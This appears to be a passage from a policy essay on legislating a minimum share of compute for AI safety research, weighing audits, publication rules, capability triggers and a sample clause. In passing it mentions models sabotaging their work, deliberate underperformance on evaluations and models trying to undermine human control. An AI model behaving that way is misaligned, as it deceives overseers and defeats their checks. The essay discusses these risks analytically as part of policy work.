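A ceiling is weaker than it looks because a later legislature can repeal it. A ceiling in federal law also would not stop California from requiring 25 percent unless Congress barred the states from exceeding it. Amodei wants a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas, so a sponsor who included such a bar could lose some of her likeliest supporters. Requiring a new vote to raise the percentage is sturdier because the percentage stays where it is if legislators do nothing.

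These limits make it harder to respond to danger. AI Futures Project's members expect AI to fully automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030, so a three-year law that began in 2027 could expire when it is needed most. Companies may also hesitate to build up safety teams for a requirement that may not last.

A trigger could delay the floor until AI reached a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. ptd wants a floor of 25 percent by 205 points, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Until models reach the trigger, the floor costs companies nothing, which should appeal to people who doubt that AI will become dangerous soon. But the extra safety research would also begin late, and with a trigger of 205 points it might begin too late to be much use.

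Raising the minimum gradually would help. If it rose from 5 percent at 169 points on the index to 25 percent at 205, it would increase by a little over half a percentage point per index point and reach 15 percent at 187. Legislators could not also vote separately on each increase, but they would see the whole schedule before voting on it.

Somebody would also have to test companies' unreleased models. AI Futures Project wants some benchmarks to be private, to make it harder for companies to train for them, and thinks auditors could probably catch a company that made its models underperform on purpose.

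### How transparent safety compute works

None of these choices ensures that the compute goes to safety research. AI Futures Project proposes transparent safety compute as a way around the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research. The two are hard to distinguish because companies know far more about their experiments than any regulator does, and much research serves both purposes. For example, a method for spotting when a model goes wrong in a long programming task could catch a model that was sabotaging its work, but it could also help train a model to program better.

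*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define capability research so that it can be limited. It treats a perfect classification as impossible and prefers to err by counting too much work as capability research. A spending floor that followed the same rule would disqualify most research that serves both safety and capabilities. A company that reported 5 percent by its own definition might have only 2 percent under this stricter one, so a floor it seemed to meet already could require cuts elsewhere.

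Compulsory publication makes the line between safety and capabilities research less important. Say a company spends $10 million of its safety compute on an experiment that would earn it $15 million if competitors didn't know the result. If it can keep the result secret, it gains $5 million by calling the experiment safety research. If it has to publish, competitors can copy the method and most of the $15 million disappears. The company would do better to run the experiment on its ordinary research compute, where it can keep the result secret. Some incentive to mislabel research remains, because a company that publishes months after a discovery can use it in the meantime. Publication also spreads any capability gains instead of preventing them, so it protects the safety budget better than it controls the speed of AI progress.

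The duty to publish has exceptions. Companies can get advance approval to withhold certain code, such as code that would reveal how a model is built, and researchers can ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in a particular case. The auditors see the complete records and must ensure that any capability progress is still published. A company can also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This removes the temptation to mislabel other work as safety research, but it may leave the safety research to people who can't examine the newest models.

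Without these exceptions, companies would keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, and researchers might mostly study a simplified model and learn little about the one customers use. Cotra's July post, *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), describes a far more open arrangement that AI Futures Project proposes for a treaty with China. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment that a researcher can run. AI Futures Project thinks this would be less desirable if the United States adopted it alone, because Chinese companies would get American methods without sharing their own, though it adds that they might steal those methods anyway.

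### Private checks

Companies could instead keep their safety research private and have auditors judge it, which AI Futures Project considers a serious alternative to its preferred design. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its main models. The government would then adjust the floor to allow for those gains. Companies could study their real models without helping competitors, but the system would depend on the auditors' judgment.

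That judgment has little scientific basis so far. Ajeya Cotra, who recently led work to inform the public about the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before anyone has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She is writing about safety claims rather than research budgets, but an auditor who can't tell whether a model is safe will also struggle to tell whether an experiment made it safer. If companies publish the work, other researchers can at least debate whether it improved safety.

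Counting chips is easier. Dean and Larsen want each company to report, perhaps every two weeks, how it divided its compute, with different chips converted to a common unit. The report would include an estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capability. These projects would be picked at random, with larger ones more likely to appear. They think the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead. They are not very confident in any particular detail.

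If 6 percent means 6 points of total compute, the error is larger than a 5 percent floor, and an auditor could not tell a company that met the floor from one that did no safety research. Full compute accounts would then be useful mainly for a high floor. If 6 percent instead means 6 percent of the share being measured, a reported 25 percent would be accurate to within 1.5 points.

A sponsor who wants to reassure critics has another reason to avoid full accounts, because a government could later use them to enforce a pause. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that compute "could be a critical lever in a future pacing effort". According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to have evaluators from several organizations check its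 figures from inside the company. For a small floor, checking that companies publish their safety research is enough.

### Denying the delay or defending it

Supporters also have to decide whether to deny that a floor would slow AI or to state the delay they expect and argue that it is worth having.

The denial could be true of a floor that companies met by using customers' compute. It is still risky, because a legislator's staff can look up what other supporters have written. They would find that AI Futures Project and ptd both value early measures as precedents for stronger ones, and that Lifland's proposal for audited compute reports is subtitled "A promising first step toward pacing the frontier".

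These writings can cause the sponsor's bill to fail even if she has never read them. The legislator in the earlier example voted no once she put the chance that a sponsor wanted a pause above 37.5 percent. Suppose she starts at 20 percent and thinks she is three times as likely to find such writings among a sponsor's allies if the sponsor wants a pause. After finding them, she should raise her estimate to 43 percent and vote no. The sponsor would do better to bring up the writings herself and say where she disagrees.

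To defend a delay, she needs an estimate of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If the example company moves 5 of its 60 capability units to safety and its labor stays the same, progress slows by about 4 percent, because (55/60)^0.45 is 0.96. Moving 20 units slows it by 17 percent. Using the square root from Gan's model instead of the 0.45 exponent gives nearly the same results. A sponsor could fairly tell a committee that a 10 percent floor would slow software progress by up to about 4 percent, and that the safety research is worth that slowdown.

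Amodei argued this way in September, when he called for slower gains in capability and said "progress will still seem fast". Both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that delays put them at a competitive disadvantage. This openness answers the charge of concealment, but not other objections, such as David Sacks's complaint about a cartel.

| Critic | Would "it won't slow AI" satisfy them? | Would "it may cost a few weeks, and that is worth it" satisfy them? |
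|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists who object to any delay | Yes, if they believe it | No |
| People who object to concealment | Not once they find allies who want a pause | Yes |
| People who fear losing the lead over China | Yes, if they believe it | Probably, if they accept AI Futures Project's estimate of a 4-to-8-month lead |
| People who suspect a cartel or regulatory capture | No | No |
| Pause advocates | No | Partly, but they want a much longer delay |

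Advocates who openly estimate how much a floor would slow AI also take a risk, because their estimate may be wrong. Giving a range is safer than giving a single number, since nobody could properly check the estimate afterwards without knowing how fast AI would have advanced with no floor.

### A sample clause

A sponsor who took the milder option at each step might write something like this:

> 1. Each frontier developer shall use at least 5 percent of its compute, averaged over a year, for safety research, or donate that compute to independent safety researchers.
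> 2. The developer shall publish the results and code within 90 days. It may withhold code that reveals how a model is built, and anything else an independent auditor allows, but it shall publish any advance in capability.
> 3. The developer may take this compute from any use. If it reduces capability research to comply, it shall say so.
> 4. The legislature may raise the minimum to at most 10 percent, by recorded vote, after a model scores 185 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an auditor reports what the research has achieved.
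> 5. The legislature expects this section to delay more capable models by no more than about six weeks.
> 6. This section expires after three years.

The six-week estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that a company starts with no safety research, must meet a 10 percent floor from the first day and takes all of the required spending from capability research. The example company would lose about 23 days on the same terms, and less if the floor stayed at 5 percent. The score of 185 is a little under halfway from GPT-6 Astra's 169 to ptd's 205, and a sponsor could defend other numbers equally well.

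An accelerationist would say that a six-week delay is still a delay, and that legislators often renew temporary laws. The clause can't rule out renewal, but it requires them to vote for it. His better objection is to the second paragraph, which would make American companies publish capability advances that Chinese companies could use. If the sponsor let companies keep those advances secret, the companies would again have a reason to pass off capability research as safety research. With the floor at 5 percent of compute, they should have few such advances to publish, but a higher floor would mean more.

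A pause advocate would think the clause does far too little. Anthropic could nearly meet it already, and any company could use the other 95 percent to build superintelligence. The ceiling would keep the minimum from rising above 10 percent even if the research showed that AI was more dangerous than anyone had thought. She might accept the clause for the sake of the published research if it left states free to require more.

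A legislator might ask why she should set a minimum when she could just require companies to report what they spend. In their Carnegie study, Ziosi and co-authors describe the dilemma behind California's SB 53: acting too early can lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for evidence can leave the public exposed. A reporting rule would produce some of that evidence at less cost. At 5 percent, the clause mostly adds a duty to publish safety research that companies might otherwise keep to themselves.

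She also has to ask whether such a small floor is worth any risk of a pause. In the earlier example, the floor was worth 10 to her, and she could accept it if it made a pause up to 5 percentage points more likely. If this weaker floor is worth only 2 to her, her limit falls to 1 point. So making the floor smaller wins her vote only if the ceiling, the expiry date and the fresh vote reduce the added risk of a pause by a larger proportion than the floor's value has fallen.
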